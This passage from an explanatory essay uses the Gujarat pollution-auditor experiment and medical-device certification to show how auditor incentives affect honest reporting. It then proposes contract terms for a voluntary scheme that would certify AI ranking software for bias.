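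The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of payment. American manufacturers pay the FDA a fee too, but unlike European manufacturers, who can choose among notified bodies, they can't take their application elsewhere if they dislike the FDA's questions. The relationship between a notified body and a manufacturer can become close. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reproduces a reply in which a notified body treats clinical data as commercially sensitive and describes itself as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer".

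Public approval doesn't guarantee safety either. A study in the medical journal JAMA found few consistent links between serious recalls and what was known about high-risk devices before approval, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that, among 903 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA, those without public information about clinical studies had a higher recall rate. This gives buyers a reason to ask for a published study, though it doesn't prove that publishing one makes a device safer.

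### Auditors chosen by lottery in Gujarat

Better evidence about payment comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers randomly varied auditors' incentives. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board.

The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new licence every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

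Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. They left 240 under the old system. For the other 233 they made several changes together:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
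- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but when the colleges measured the same factories, they found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

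| System | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditing companies worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

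The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Part of the effect comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

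The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The pollution board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for emissions far above the limit. The dirtiest factories were therefore the most likely to face these penalties after an honest report, and they made nearly all the reductions.

### Why nobody knows which change worked

Each factory got either the whole package or none of it, so the experiment measures only the combined effect. To separate the effects of the four changes fully, the researchers would have needed to test all 16 combinations. With 473 factories, that would have left about 30 per combination, too few for useful estimates.

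Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, and something else could have changed that January.

The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can still invent readings. If the factory chooses its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone checks a fifth of their work. And an auditor assigned at random can still take a bribe. Copying only the cheapest change is therefore unlikely to bring most of the benefit.

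When Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015, factories still paid for their audits, but software assigned the auditors at random and the price was fixed. J-PAL gives results for the original experiment but not for the statewide version, so it is unclear how well the latter works.

### Terms a voluntary AI scheme could set

A certification scheme can adopt most of these remedies without a law forcing firms to join. The ten-person firm could still choose not to apply, but if it applied, it would have to accept the scheme's terms.

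Most importantly, the firm would not be allowed to choose its certifier. It would pay a fixed fee to the scheme, which would pick a qualified certifier at random and pay it the same amount whatever the result. A certifier would then lose no future work for failing the ranking software. This requires enough competent certifiers to choose from.

A second laboratory could repeat a random fifth of the tests. If the bias test costs €12,800, as estimated earlier, this would add about €2,560 per product on average, or a tenth of the €26,000 that certification might cost. Repeat tests should be easier for software than for chimneys, whose emissions change from day to day. The scheme could keep the tested version and the CVs, so the second laboratory could run exactly the same test. A bonus for accuracy would also work for these tests, but not for matters of judgement, such as whether the firm has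 described its training data adequately, because those have no correct result to compare with.

The scheme's owner could also look, at almost no cost, for suspicious clusters of results just within the limit. Suppose the scheme allows an average gap of up to five places between men and women with identical CVs. If one certifier reports many gaps of 4.8 or 4.9, someone should repeat its tests. Honest results can cluster there too, because firms adjust their software until it just passes, so the pattern justifies an investigation but doesn't prove cheating.

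None of this would have caught PIP, which deceived its assessor. To catch that kind of deception, the scheme has to check that customers are using the product it certified. A tester could use the supermarket chain's account to compare the live product's rankings with those of the stored version, much as an inspector could cut open an implant taken from a clinic. The surgeon who wrote about ruptured implants had better information than TÜV's auditors did, so the scheme should also require certifiers to investigate complaints, answer the people who send them, and tell the scheme's owner about serious ones.

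The scheme could establish liability by contract, requiring certifiers that skip a required test or ignore a warning to compensate buyers, up to a limit. Buyers would then not depend on how a particular country's courts interpret a certifier's duties. Certifiers would need insurance and would pass the cost on to the firms they certify, so the limit would have to be fairly low for a product sold by a ten-person firm.

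In Gujarat, a factory that refused an audit risked closure, and the worst polluters cleaned up because the board would punish them. A voluntary scheme lacks that threat, so a software firm that dislikes strict terms can buy an easier certificate elsewhere or go without one. The supermarket chain can prevent this only by naming the scheme it accepts when it asks for offers. If it asks only for "independent certification", the seller again chooses its own assessor.
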